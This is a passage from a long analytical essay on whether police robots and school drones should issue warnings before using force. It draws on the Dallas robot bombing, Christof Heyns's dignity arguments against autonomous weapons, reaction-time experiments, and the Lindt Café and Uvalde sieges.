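Oborski's line between talking and acting is easy to teach, but read literally, it would keep the operator talking to someone who has raised a gun and not yet fired. The U.S. Department of Justice reviewers' test, which is based on likely future actions, could justify force at that point. The pilots may not apply Oborski's rule literally, since Marston told Straight Arrow that his commanders can recognise when someone is getting ready to shoot. Jonathan Thompson of the National Sheriffs' Association described the difficulty to The Washington Times as a fine line between someone trying to do harm and someone likely to.

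### Where the drones are, and how far anyone has tested them

Deltona High School, north of Orlando, was the first school in the country to install the system and began using it in autumn 2026. It has about 1,700 students, and the company planned 39 drones for the building. Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* reported in October that three more Florida schools and five in Georgia were preparing to adopt the drones, but officials said the system wasn't yet working in at least five participating schools. The school district in Broward County, Florida, said it hadn't authorised any specific use of the drones, including pepper spray. A Georgia district was still waiting for its 24 drones in late September. Marston had told Von Quednow in August that three Florida counties and five Georgia schools were using the drones, which overstated their use if the officials were right.

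John Adams Academy, a charter school in Colorado, planned to pay for its own drones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026). In March, two Texas districts, Boerne and Spring Branch, wanted the system but hadn't found the money, according to Hartman's *Photos* (2026).

Marston acknowledged in October that nobody had used the drones in an actual school shooting. The evidence so far comes from demonstrations on dummies and drills with police and actors. These can show that a pilot can find and hit a target in a mostly empty building, but not whether a gunman would stop or how well a pilot would do in a corridor full of running children. The 60-second figure remains a target until someone evaluates the system. The company has applied for grants to pay for an evaluation and says it wants one in a peer-reviewed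 journal.

In November, Jeff Ross of Brecourt Solutions, a competitor, described a different device, which a piloted drone would carry up to the attacker's gun, where it would release tiny magnets to jam the moving parts. Volný's *Dron, který dokáže zneškodnit střelce?* notes that no independent test has confirmed the company's results. The device could reach customers by the end of 2027. If it worked, it would make acting at once easier to defend, because a mistake would disable a person's gun but leave the person mostly unhurt.

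### Wrong targets, closed doors and easy force

A mistake with the current drones would do more harm than that. According to Police1, Marston told Texas lawmakers that a drone hitting someone at 60 to 70 miles an hour "will cause significant injury" and that the company would send several waves of drones. Curtis Lavarello, who leads a school safety consultancy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he worries about pilots hitting a fleeing student, or mistaking a police officer for the gunman after a false alarm. Kenneth Trump, another school security consultant, doubts that the attacker will be alone and easy to identify in the first moments, and warns of "a high risk of unintended consequences".

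The company replies that people fly every drone, under a commander with at least ten years of hostage-rescue experience. That experience should help them judge how somebody is holding a gun, but it helps less when the view is poor. One commenter in Police1's *Can drones help police stop school shooters?* compared a drone's camera feed to looking through a straw. On camera, an officer firing back could look like the gunman. Using force without a warning gives up the chance that a shout would expose the mistake. The company carries insurance of up to $5 million for each bystander injury from a pepper round or flash grenade, which would compensate an injured child but wouldn't prevent the mistake.

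Because the drones can't get through closed doors, a gunman who knows about them has a reason to shut himself in a classroom with children. Marston told DroneLife (2025) that in such a case the drones would guard the area. That amounts to containing a barricaded suspect, which the federal reviewers told police never to do when the gunman has victims with him. Officers would still have to go in, though the drones could show them where he is.

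Marston also proposes breaking windows to distract an attacker. In *Florida High Schools Deploy Drones to Boost Campus Safety*, he compares this with the SAS rescue. When the SAS blew in the embassy's windows, soldiers came through them straight afterwards. The window they broke by accident, before anyone was ready to enter, only alerted the gunmen. A drone that smashes a classroom window while the police are still minutes away would also only alert the attacker.

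Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union has a broader worry that drones make force too easy. He told Straight Arrow that officers would overuse a remote weapon that puts them at little risk, as he says they have overused Tasers, which were supposed to replace guns but often became an extra tool. Axon, which makes the Taser, halted its own plan for Taser-equipped drones in 2022 after much of its ethics board resigned. Marston has told the Dallas Observer that drones are less militarising than armed officers everywhere. But he told Blad that schools with drones will still need their officers, which weakens the comparison because the drones would not replace armed officers. He also says the company has no plans to fit lethal weapons. EFF objects that whether police drones carry weapons now depends more on company ethics than on law, and a company can change its plans.

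### The Dallas bomb

Dallas police used a robot to kill Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old army veteran who had shot dead five police officers at the end of a protest march on 7 July 2016. Police had cornered him in a college building, where a negotiator talked with him for about two hours and officers exchanged fire with him. According to the police chief, David Brown, Johnson laughed, sang, asked how many officers he had killed and said he wanted to kill more. He also claimed to have planted bombs, though police later found none in the area.

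Brown asked his tactical officers for a plan and approved their proposal to attach explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot. In the early hours of 8 July, they drove the robot close to where Johnson was sheltering and set off about a pound of C-4, a military explosive, killing him.

Brown's public accounts don't mention anyone telling Johnson that a bomb was coming. He knew that police had surrounded him, and he had hours to give up. But an invitation to come out doesn't warn a suspect that police will use force, let alone a bomb delivered by a robot. The police had an obvious reason not to tell him, since he could have shot at the robot, moved away or rushed the officers. In 2018 a Dallas County grand jury declined to indict the officers involved, but that decision set no precedent, and no court appears to have ruled on whether the bomb was a reasonable use of force.

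Dallas is weaker support for acting at once than it seems when people cite it as a case of a machine stopping a killer when nothing else would. Johnson was shooting at officers who had surrounded him and had already spent hours talking to him. Brown said he saw no other option that wouldn't have put his officers in grave danger. That is a strong reason not to send officers down the corridor, but it doesn't show that the police had to use the bomb that night, when they might have pulled back behind cover and kept talking. Johnson's claim about other bombs made waiting look more dangerous than it turned out to be, though Brown couldn't have known that.

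Brown said he would do the same again in the same circumstances. Critics feared that other departments would copy him in less dangerous ones. Six years later, Dallas was still the only known case of American police killing someone with a robot, but San Francisco was debating a request from its police to arm their robots.

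## The case against letting a machine decide

The arguments for warning first and for acting at once both lead to a rule that someone could write into software. A third group objects to giving software the choice at all. Some of its members think machines would choose badly, a problem that better machines could in principle fix. Others think a machine shouldn't hold this power even if it made fewer mistakes than any officer. Many people believe both.

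### Reading, weighing and talking

*A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, gives the fullest version of the practical objection. Under human rights law, police may kill only if the force is necessary, proportionate to the threat and a last resort to protect life. The report argues that autonomous weapons, which apply force without a person's approval, would have serious trouble meeting each requirement.

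To judge whether force is necessary, a machine has to judge whether a man holding a pistol is about to shoot. The signs may be in his face and tone of voice, which Human Rights Watch thinks software could miss or misread. Police officers can often tell what another person intends partly because they are human too. The suspect may also behave differently in front of a machine. Most people have some idea of what a police officer expects from them, but a man facing a robot may not know what it will treat as surrender. He may show fear, which the software may classify as a threat. A warning that tells him how to surrender would reduce the confusion.

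Proportionality requires a judgement about the particular person. Officers can consider the person's background, mental state and demands. A programmer can't list every combination of these in advance, and a crude rule would lead to serious mistakes. Software that classed any raised handgun as an attack would have treated Ryan Cole, the Texas teenager with a gun to his own head, the same as a man aiming at a hostage.

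Force can be a last resort only if someone has considered the alternatives, and talking is often the best of them. Human Rights Watch thought it unlikely that a machine could defuse a standoff as a person could. Machines can already do simpler parts of this work, such as giving warnings. *Human rights implications of autonomous weapon systems in domestic law enforcement* (Spagnolo, 2017) describes the SGR-A1, a sentry that Samsung developed for South Korea's border with the North. It can issue spoken warnings and recognise signs of surrender, such as a person dropping a weapon and raising their hands. It can reportedly also fire on an intruder who ignores the warnings, though Samsung disputes that it can decide to shoot by itself. A 2014 United Nations report mentions a German system that releases tear gas if an intruder ignores a warning and goes further into a restricted area.

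Both machines guard areas where nobody should be, so their task is much easier than that of a robot in a bedroom with a hostage. Software in 2026 can hold a long spoken conversation, so the forecast about negotiation seems less certain than it did in April 2025, though no machine is yet known to have talked a gunman into surrendering.

Human Rights Watch admits that human officers violate the same rights, sometimes egregiously. The practical objection therefore depends on how a machine compares with the officer who would otherwise respond, and who may be frightened. The objection is also stronger against machines using force than against machines giving warnings. A machine that wrongly warns a man holding a lighter will scare him and may provoke him, but it has not yet sprayed or shot him. A police department could accept the whole objection and still let a machine give warnings by itself,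 provided that a person decided whether to use force.

### Heyns's argument from dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, reported to the UN on unlawful killings from 2010 to 2016. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), he asked whether machines can choose targets properly and, separately, whether they should. He would have banned weapons that lack what he and others call meaningful human control, even if machines came to choose targets better than soldiers and a ban therefore led to more deaths. The phrase has no settled definition, but it requires people to make the real decisions and to have enough control to be answerable for what happens.

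His argument begins with the right to life, which forbids arbitrary killing. He took from Peter Asaro the idea that people may use deadly force only after considering the decision themselves. They can't give a machine the authority to kill without human thought, because they have no such authority themselves. A killing that no human has considered is therefore arbitrary, even if soldiers could lawfully have shot the victim.

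Heyns argued that a programmer's consideration is not enough, because the programmer decides in advance about people who are still hypothetical. He compared this with laws that require a death sentence for everyone convicted of a certain crime. Human rights bodies condemn those laws because they stop a judge from considering the individual.

Heyns then turned to dignity. He argued that a machine treats its target as an object to remove and leaves that person with nobody to plead with. A soldier can decide not to shoot even when the law allows it, and replacing him with a machine takes away that second barrier. Heyns conceded that people under attack in war seldom get a real chance to appeal for mercy, but he thought the hope of it was worth protecting. In his view, the right to life protects a dignified life and not mere survival, so counting the lives saved can't settle whether a machine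 should decide.

Heyns thought the argument was stronger for police work. In *Human rights and the use of autonomous weapons systems* (2016), he pointed out that police, unlike soldiers, have a duty to protect the public, and that the rules on police force demand more personal judgement than the rules of war. He concluded that fully autonomous weapons should have no role in law enforcement. He was also concerned about force that isn't meant to kill. His 2014 United Nations report gave the example of unmanned systems used on striking mineworkers, who could easily see even less-lethal force from a machine as less than human treatment.

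### A hostage the machine could save

The 2017 paper is about war, but its reasoning should also apply to a hostage situation. Suppose the robot has entered the bedroom and lost its radio link, so nobody outside can see what is happening or control it. The man puts the pistol to the woman's head and begins to count down from five. Suppose also that the software's interpretation of the scene is correct and the pepper gel will work. The woman will live if the robot sprays the man, but die if it waits for a person to decide.

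Heyns's argument implies that the robot should not spray, because nobody has considered this particular man in this room. Whoever wrote the rule was thinking of gunmen in general, and the man can't appeal to anyone's humanity. Heyns accepted that refusing full autonomy could lead to deaths that machines would have prevented.

But several of his supporting arguments are weaker here than in war. Pepper gel isn't meant to kill, so the point about arbitrary killing applies only if the man dies. Otherwise the case rests almost entirely on dignity. The comparison with automatic death sentences also fits poorly, because a convicted prisoner is in custody and a judge has time to think about him.

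Heyns also relied on a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court. The judges struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an airliner that terrorists were using as a weapon. Heyns took this to mean that legislators shouldn't decide in advance, for a hypothetical case, that the state may kill a certain category of people. But the judges objected on grounds of dignity because innocent passengers and crew would be killed. They saw no such violation in shooting down an aircraft with only the attackers on board, who had created the danger and could end it. The man with the pistol has likewise created the danger and can end it.

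A warning would partly answer the objection from dignity, because the man could still change what happens to him. If police use such machines at all, dignity is a reason to have them give a warning first. But Heyns also wanted a person who might spare a man even when the law allowed force. Software that checks whether the gun is on the floor can't make that choice. In this bedroom, the four-second warning would also use up most of the countdown.

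### The hostage's own right to life

The woman has a right to life too, and European human rights law requires states to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. Spagnolo sets out the usual test, from the European Court of Human Rights' 1998 judgment in *Osman v. the United Kingdom*. Authorities must take reasonable steps within their powers if they knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person. Spagnolo uses the test to argue that an operator who sees an imminent threat to someone's life should halt the machine.

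The same test applies to the woman on the floor. The police know where she is and what the man may do to her. If they have put a machine in the room that could save her and programmed it to do nothing, they share some responsibility for her death. Letting her die so that a human being can make the decision about her captor seems to value his dignity above hers, even though he could end the danger by lowering the gun and she can do nothing.

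In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, Saxon (2016) argues that if an autonomous weapon could feasibly reduce the need for lethal force, human rights law should require its use. He would bar the machine from using lethal force unless a suspect immediately endangers other people nearby, as a hostage-taker does, because police needn't kill to protect a machine. Yet he doesn't endorse machines that decide alone, because he thinks delegating complex moral judgements to them violates human dignity, including that of the officers, who would lose practice in making such judgements. He prefers systems in which people and machines depend on each other.

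Heyns answered directly that no right always takes precedence. Aronson, in *Science, technology, and human rights*, quotes him as saying that dignity "must in some cases be able to trump other rights", including the right to life. Aronson, a friend and admirer of Heyns, calls this "not necessarily a satisfying conclusion". Aronson is right, because showing that dignity can sometimes take precedence doesn't show that it should in the bedroom case.

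Heyns tried to show why letting a machine decide is wrong in itself by comparing it to torture, which human rights law forbids even when it might reveal where a bomb is. But torture is wrong whoever orders it, and few people would compare the gel to torture if an officer had pressed the button. The comparison works only if one already believes that the machine's decision is wrong in itself, which is the point in dispute.

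Heyns had a better answer, which concerns the general rule rather than the single case. The example assumes that the software is right, but police would have to write a rule that also covers the bedrooms where it is wrong. Heyns also warned that a weapon acceptable in one case may invite abuse in others, as with landmines, and that people tend to defer to technology when decisions are complicated. On this view, a rule under which the woman dies is justified because it protects more people overall. The argument is serious, but it depends on how often machines err and how far police would misuse them. Good enough evidence on those points could defeat it, whereas the argument from dignity was supposed to hold regardless of the evidence.

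Some sceptics think critics like Heyns think too highly of people. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, denies that the case against autonomous weapons depends on faith in human goodness. The laws of war were written for people, with human abilities and limits, and they are poorly suited to a machine that has no conception of a violent death. Much the same is true of the law on police force. This is a good argument for writing new rules before deploying such machines, but it doesn't give the woman any reason to accept that this one should leave her to die.

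Heyns's view of human control may resolve the dilemma in many hostage cases. He thought control could be meaningful even if people only programmed the machine, so long as they had a real chance to override it. He also thought control might be meaningful over a weapon that went into a building to attack one commander whom a person had identified, if the attack came soon after launch. Similarly, before the robot goes in, a police commander could study the man on camera, decide that force is justified if he puts the gun to the woman's head, and authorise it for the next two minutes. If the link then failed, the machine would decide only when to use force. Heyns might have objected that nobody could still override it, but a person would have considered this particular man and woman. The plan wouldn't help a hostage whom the robot found before anyone had looked into the room.

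### How much each group would forbid

Human Rights Watch would probably reject even the two-minute authorisation. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people or inherently operate without meaningful human control, and to require such control over all others. The ban wouldn't cover remote-controlled or human-authorised robots, so an officer with a working link could still spray the man. At least 129 countries support negotiating a binding treaty. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, went further on protests, saying in 2020 that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly.

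In 2014 Heyns also questioned whether remote-controlled weapons should be considered lawful in policing as readily as in war, partly because unmanned systems generally can't capture anyone.

The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, proposes a moratorium on all robotic force against people, lethal or less-lethal, regardless of who or what controls the robot. It argues that legal protections for officers and weak oversight make the risk unreasonable at present, and that researchers know too little about how armed robots affect people. Both reasons also apply when a person makes the decision. The moratorium could last until a task force had studied the products on the market, consulted the communities most likely to encounter them, and proposed safeguards, which might include removing immunity for reckless or negligent conduct that leads to injury.

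The moratorium would also forbid police to use a robot to threaten someone physically. A strict reading could rule out the warning itself. An armed robot that plays "or we will use force" is plainly making a threat, and an unarmed one that relays the same words from officers outside may be too. Police could still use either robot to ask the man to come out or to relay a negotiator's voice.

EFF wants a permanent ban on arming police robots and drones, even in extreme cases such as Dallas in 2016. It argues that an officer at the scene usually knows more about the danger and the chances to calm things down than one watching a laptop miles away. The remote officer may also feel less for the person on the screen. EFF also worries that hackers could take over an armed machine. Its main argument is that tools police acquire for emergencies end up in ordinary use. Cell-site simulators, which trick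 nearby phones into connecting to them, began as battlefield equipment, and police later used one to catch a man who had stolen $57 worth of food.

The hostage case is harder for these two groups than for Heyns, because they would stop the police from using a robot to save the hostage even when an officer is watching and has decided to act. EFF answers that police would come to use the exception more widely. Its examples show that this has happened with surveillance tools, but those are much easier to use unnoticed than a robot that injures someone. Hardly any American police department has had an armed robot, so the American record can't settle the question.

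### San Francisco and the states

In late 2022, San Francisco publicly debated whether police could use robots to kill. A new California law required police to get elected officials' approval for military-style equipment, including robots. Aaron Peskin, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, added a line to the draft policy forbidding police to use robots as force against anyone. The police struck it out and wrote a version that let them use robots to kill when a risk to life was imminent and outweighed any other force option.

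On 29 November the board approved the policy by eight votes to three. Amendments required officers to try other kinds of force or de-escalation first, or to conclude that neither would work, and left the decision to a few senior officers. The department said it had no plans to put guns on robots but might send one in with explosives. After a week of protest the board reversed itself, barred deadly force by robot for the time being and sent the question back to committee. The opponents still opposed the policy after the de-escalation requirement was added, and since every robot in the dispute was remote-controlled, their position was closer to EFF's than to Heyns's.

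California has no similar statewide ban. In 2024 the legislature passed a bill to restrict weapons on robots and drones, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

A few states acted earlier, but only on drones. Virginia and Maine passed laws in 2015 that bar their police from using weaponised drones. North Dakota's law, also passed in 2015, bans only lethal weapons on police drones, because legislators narrowed a bill that would have banned less-lethal ones as well. Like the federal aviation rules, these laws don't cover ground robots, whereas the kind of bill that Guariglia described in November 2026 would cover both drones and ground robots.

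## What a delay costs hostages and bystanders

A city that lets its police use robots to apply force has to decide how long a robot should wait before using force. That depends on how much harm an armed person can do in a few seconds. Laboratory experiments show roughly how fast people can shoot, though researchers designed most of them to study the danger to officers. Records of mass shootings and inquiries into sieges are better evidence of the harm to hostages and bystanders.

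### Four-tenths of a second

The best-known experiment comes from Texas State University, home of ALERRT, a centre that trains American police to respond to active shooters. In *Reasonableness and Reaction Time*, Blair, Pollock and colleagues (2011) recruited 24 men, mostly experienced SWAT officers, and 30 volunteers, nearly all students with no police experience, to play armed suspects. Each officer turned to face a suspect 10 feet away, with his pistol already aimed, and ordered the suspect to put the gun down. The suspect held a training pistol either at the side, pointing at the floor, or against his or her own head. The researchers told four out of five suspects to try to shoot the officer at some point after the order and the rest to surrender, and the officers didn't know which to expect. Both sides fired wax-filled training rounds, and the researchers timed the shots from video.

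In the 159 usable exchanges, suspects fired an average of 0.38 seconds after their gun hand first moved, and officers fired an average of 0.39 seconds after the same movement. Officers fired first in 39% of exchanges, suspects fired first in 49%, and the rest were ties. When officers did fire first, it was by less than 0.2 seconds, so the suspect would usually still have got a shot off.

The officers lost their advantage because they had more to do. The suspect had already decided to shoot and only had to move, while the officer had to see the movement, work out that it wasn't a surrender, decide to fire and pull the trigger. Suspects with the gun to their own heads fired about as quickly as those holding it at their sides. Someone in Ryan Cole's position could therefore turn the gun on others almost at once, though this is not evidence of whether he wants to.

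Blair and colleagues discarded another 33 exchanges, 23 of them because the suspect fired before the officer had finished the first command. These 23 are the closest the experiment comes to testing a warning, and they show that someone who has already decided to fire can do so in the middle of an order. They made up 12% of the exchanges in which the suspect was supposed to shoot. Counting them all as defeats would lower the officers' share of clear wins from 39% to 34%.

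But the 23 exchanges don't show that the order provoked anyone. Before the officer spoke, the researchers had already told these students to shoot, and the students fired too early. The experiment also can't show how often a warning works. A warning is mainly meant to change a person's mind, and no participant was free to do that because the researchers had also chosen who would surrender.

### Later experiments

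Blair and colleagues called their result a best case for the police, because the rooms were well lit, nobody moved around, and the officers knew that every suspect would have a gun. Later work mostly supports them. In *Throwing a chair could save officers’ lives during room entries*, Blair and Martaindale (2017) describe tests in which SWAT officers entered a room knowing that an armed student was waiting and where. The officers took 0.55 seconds on average to fire and the students took 0.59, but a few very slow students raised the students' average, and the officers fired first in only 43% of the runs.

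In the 2017 experiment, researchers tried to improve those odds by having a chair thrown through the doorway just before the officer went in. The chair slowed the person waiting inside, and *A scientific examination of the 21-foot rule* (Sandel, Martaindale and Blair, 2020) reports that it gave officers a slight advantage. A small robot entering ahead of officers might distract a gunman in the same way. The advantage would last a fraction of a second, so the officers would have to be right behind the robot, where he could shoot them.

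In 2022, researchers working with the Force Science Institute, which studies police shootings and trains officers, used motion sensors to time suspects' movements. Kliem and Blake report in *Force Science validates legacy research findings* that a person in a driver's seat took half a second on average to aim and fire through the nearest window, and about a quarter of a second at the fastest. An earlier study had found almost the same average. Officers are slower outside the simplest tests. Some took nearly 2.5 seconds to move, draw and fire in a simulated traffic stop where they didn't know whether anyone would attack. Stephen James, who runs a simulation laboratory at Washington State University, estimates that officers who wait until a weapon is pointing at them are at a disadvantage of two to three seconds, according to Michigan Public's *Two men killed while pointing guns at the ground*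 (2024).

Researchers disagree more about what officers should do because of these times than about the times themselves. Blair and colleagues imagined an officer who twice orders a man to drop a gun that is pointed at the ground, then shoots him although he has made no hostile move. They thought the shooting would be lawful, partly because the officer was close, had no cover and couldn't expect to fire first. But they also wrote that their findings don't justify shooting everyone who fails to comply, and advised officers to stay behind cover and keep their distance. Kliem also rejects a "shoot first" reading of this research in *Action vs. Reaction*.

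The death of Roger Fortson, a 23-year-old airman in Florida, shows the danger of that reading. In May 2024, a sheriff's deputy answering a report of a domestic disturbance knocked on his door and called out, "Sheriff's office, open the door!" Fortson, who was alone, opened it with a pistol pointed at the floor and raised his other hand, palm open. The deputy said "Step back" and shot him at almost the same moment. Fortson had heard who was outside, but he had no time to obey the order to step back.

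A robot at that door could have waited to see whether the pistol came up, because these reaction times matter for a robot only if someone else is within range.

### A tenth of a second and a telephone

A very short delay may also prevent mistakes. Paul Taylor, a former officer who teaches criminal justice at the University of Colorado Denver, tested 313 officers in a simulator. In the scene Remsberg describes in *Study*, a possible trespasser stood with his hands in his pockets for six seconds, then whipped one out and pointed either a gun or a mobile phone. Some officers began with their pistol aimed at him and others with it held at navel height. Those who started lower took slightly longer to fire at the gun, averaging 0.62 seconds compared with 0.51 for those already aiming. Every officer who faced the gun fired. When the man held a phone, 30% of the officers who started lower shot him,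 compared with 64% of those already aiming, according to Wyoming Public Media (2020).

Taylor offers several possible explanations. Raised arms and a raised pistol may block the officer's view of the suspect's hands, or the extra 0.11 seconds may let the officer see what the object is and stop. If the blocked view caused the errors, the designer of an autonomous system can avoid them by mounting the camera away from the weapon, and waiting gains nothing. But if the extra time prevented errors, cutting a tenth of a second from the system's decision may lead to more mistaken shootings. Taylor wants much more research before any department bases a policy on the findings.

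### What a machine could speed up

Blair and colleagues cite an experiment in which police in Tempe, Arizona, took 0.31 seconds to fire when a light came on. Registering the light took 0.23 seconds of that, and moving the finger took 0.08. When the officers had to interpret several rows of lights, the total rose to 0.56 seconds, and 9% of them fired when they shouldn't have.

Software could shorten the time spent registering a movement and deciding how to respond, which is most of the delay, but only in a supervised or fully autonomous system. If a person has to approve the force, they must still see the movement and decide, and the video link adds further lag. The remote-controlled machines that police have now would therefore save almost none of this time.

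A man starting to raise a pistol and a man starting to lay it on the floor may look alike for the first tenth of a second or so. When they do, even the fastest software can't distinguish them until more of the movement has happened.

The machine must then aim, and the force has to travel and take effect. Suppose a nozzle is already pointing at the man's face from 10 feet away and the gel travels at 50 feet a second. The gel reaches him in 0.2 seconds, which is more than half the time Blair's suspects needed to raise a gun and fire. If the nozzle has to turn first, he may have fired before the gel leaves it. The gel then has to get into his eyes and hurt enough to stop him, and he can still pull the trigger with his eyes shut.

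Less-lethal force sometimes doesn't stop people. Sandel and colleagues describe a 2018 case in Oklahoma City in which a man with a knife and a screwdriver charged at officers. A Taser and beanbag rounds had no effect on him, and the officers shot him dead.

These physical delays weaken the claim that a machine could save a hostage by reacting faster than an officer. With pepper gel, a machine that waits for the man to start raising his pistol will usually be too late, however fast its software is. To be reliably in time, it would have to spray him before he moves, which means using force based on a prediction of what he will do.

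### The officer's danger and the hostage's

Blair and colleagues measured how quickly a suspect could shoot an officer who was already aiming at him. In the bedroom, the man's pistol may already be pointing at the woman on the floor. If it is, and he has decided to fire, he only has to move his finger, which took the officers in Tempe 0.08 seconds. If it is pointing elsewhere, he needs perhaps 0.4 seconds to turn it on her and fire. A four-second order gives him at least ten times as long as he needs.

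The gunman had just as long to shoot the hostage before the robot arrived, and he hasn't. His speed shows that he could kill her during a warning, but not that a warning makes him more likely to. The warning would lead to her death only if he shot during those seconds and immediate force would have stopped him. Whether he shoots depends on his intentions and on whether the order provokes him, while the effect of immediate force depends on the gel. Reaction-time experiments don't measure his intentions, because their participants are told to shoot.

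Surprise also puts the hostage-taker in the position of the officer in the experiment, who had to react to the suspect. A hostage-taker who doesn't expect a robot has to notice it, understand what it is and decide what to do. As supporters of immediate action say, a warning gives up that advantage, which is about half a second if he reacts like the students waiting for SWAT officers, and perhaps more if he isn't watching the door.

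A robot that replaced officers only indoors would protect them, but less than one might think. Tactical Science reports in *25 Years of Data on Officers Shot During Active Shooter Events* that at least one officer was shot while responding to about one in ten American attacks from 2000 to 2024. Of those officers whose location is known, more than three-quarters were outside, often in or beside their cars.

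### How fast people are hit in a mass shooting

Once someone is shooting people, estimating the harm from a delay no longer requires guessing his intentions. The FBI's newest annual count, published in July 2026, lists 34 active-shooter incidents in the United States in 2025, according to WaterISAC's *FBI Report* (2026). The count is probably too low. Riedman's *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report* identifies several school attacks that fit the FBI's definition but are missing from the count.

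Figures on how long attacks last are older and cover fewer cases. *Active Shooter Facts*, a page from Apex Officer, which sells police training simulators, cites FBI figures showing that 69.8% of incidents ended within five minutes and 36.5% within two. BankersOnline's *Active shooter incident response* notes that these percentages come from only 63 incidents of known length, so they represent 44 and 23 attacks. The Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Mass Public Shootings 2025* (2026) also says most attacks last only a few minutes.

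The FBI and ALERRT jointly keep a larger set of records, covering 597 attacks from 2000 to 2024, a few of them with knives or vehicles. City of Madison's *2000-2024 Active Attack Data* (2025) reports a median of four people killed or wounded per attack and says 58.3% of the attacks ended before police arrived.

If a gunman hits four people in five minutes, he hits one every 75 seconds on average. Pausing six seconds to give a warning and wait for a response would then lead to roughly one more person shot for every 12 or 13 pauses. If he hits four people in two minutes, it would be roughly one more for every five pauses. Both estimates assume that immediate force would have stopped him at once.

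Some attacks are much faster. At Santa Fe High School in Texas in 2018, a gunman killed 10 people and wounded 13. Martaindale and Blair write that two school police officers reached the scene about three minutes after the alert. If the gunman hit nearly all of the 23 victims in those three minutes, he hit someone about every eight seconds, and a six-second pause would have added about three-quarters of a victim on average. So the supporters' example of one victim every ten seconds is realistic for a very bad attack, but several times too fast for a typical one.

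An average also doesn't show when people are hit. Many are probably hit near the start, before others have run or locked their doors. A pause by a drone that is already in the building and arrives in 15 seconds may therefore lead to more people being hit than the same pause by an officer who arrives three minutes later. This is another reason for the drone to give its order in flight.

Arriving sooner matters far more than leaving out the verbal order. Blair, Nichols and colleagues report in *Civilian Response to Active Shooter Events* that police took three minutes on average to arrive and several more to find and stop the attacker. Pete Blair, who directs ALERRT, told WKMG's *Ready to respond* (2022) that three minutes is about as fast as police will get. A machine that arrives one minute sooner and then pauses six seconds for the order is still 54 seconds ahead.

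The records also suggest that few active shooters give up. Of the 249 attacks still going on when police arrived, 16 (6%) ended with the attacker surrendering. Police shot 132 attackers and subdued 54, and another 47 killed themselves. But these totals don't show who heard an order or had time to obey one, so the 6% doesn't measure how well warnings work.

*Active Shooter Incidents in the United States 2024* (FBI, 2025) excludes barricade and hostage situations from its count, so its figures don't apply to a standoff. A designer who used them to program a robot for the bedroom standoff would be preparing it for a different kind of incident.

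### The Lindt Café

On 15 December 2014, Man Haron Monis took 18 people hostage in the Lindt Café in central Sydney. He had a shotgun and said he had a bomb, which turned out to be false. He refused to speak directly to police negotiators. New South Wales police surrounded the café and followed their usual strategy for sieges, "contain and negotiate".

Police could force entry either in a deliberate action, at a time of their own choosing, or in an emergency action, in response to something Monis had done. The death or serious injury of a hostage was to trigger an emergency action. Commanders could also order one if they judged that such harm had become imminent, a condition the coroner called the "secondary, intangible trigger".

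At 2.03 the next morning, Monis fired his first shot, but the police didn't go in. Ten minutes later he killed the café's manager, Tori Johnson, and the police stormed the building immediately. Some of their bullets broke up on furniture and other objects, and fragments killed Katrina Dawson, a hostage who was taking cover on the floor. Three other hostages were wounded, and Monis died.

SBS's *Key aspects of Lindt siege police response* reports that the coroner, Michael Barnes, found the triggers appropriate but thought commanders had too little guidance for judging when the danger to the hostages outweighed the danger of breaking in. It also reports that he accepted that the supposed bomb made an early entry very risky. He criticised the ten-minute delay after the 2.03 shot. In the NSW Coroners Court's *Inquest into the deaths arising from the Lindt Café siege*, he concluded that police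 should have gone in after that shot, once they had taken a brief time to gather information. By then negotiation had little or no chance, and the remaining hostages were in extreme danger.

DW's *Australian police strategy criticized in 2014 Sydney deadly siege inquiry* (2017) reports that one victim's mother told Australian television she would never understand "a calculated decision that you wait for someone to die". Her objection applies with more force to software. A rule that lets a machine act only after a hostage has come to harm is easy to write and check, but whoever writes it accepts in advance that one hostage may have to be hurt first. A rule based on imminent danger avoids that, but experienced commanders in Sydney couldn't apply theirs with any confidence.

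The coroner's conclusion suggests that a machine could alert its commander at the first gunshot and ask for a decision within seconds. A gunshot is nearly as easy to detect as a dead hostage, and it may come before anyone has died. The machine shouldn't treat every shot as permission to use force, since a gun can go off by accident. Barnes also warned that nobody could be certain a better response would have saved more people. The police entered too late to save Johnson, and their entry killed Dawson.

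The ten-minute delay in the Lindt Café siege was a hundred times as long as the six-second warning interval. It happened because commanders hadn't decided to act, and Monis already knew that the police were outside. The siege is therefore good evidence that police should decide in advance what will prompt them to enter, but it gives only weak support for entering without a verbal warning.

### Seventy-seven minutes in Uvalde

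In May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. Hundreds of officers came to the school, but they treated him as a barricaded suspect and took 77 minutes to stop him. Here too, a six-second verbal order would have added only about a thousandth to that time.

The harm caused by the delay is harder to determine. A committee of the Texas legislature concluded in 2022 that the gunman had probably killed most of his victims before any officer entered the building. Those people would have died even if the police had gone straight to the classroom. But some of the wounded were still alive during the wait, and each minute without treatment mattered for them whether or not he kept firing, a harm that a count of shots per minute leaves out.

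Texas prosecuted one of the first officers to arrive, Adrian Gonzales. According to Campus Security Today (2026), prosecutors argued that he had failed to follow his active-shooter training and had done nothing in the early moments, though he had enough time and information to act. His defence was that he hadn't seen the gunman and had worked to evacuate children from other classrooms. The jury acquitted him. A machine wouldn't have hesitated out of fear, but it could also have gone to the wrong place, and it would have waited in the corridor with the officers if its commander had told it the gunman was barricaded.

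### How hostages die

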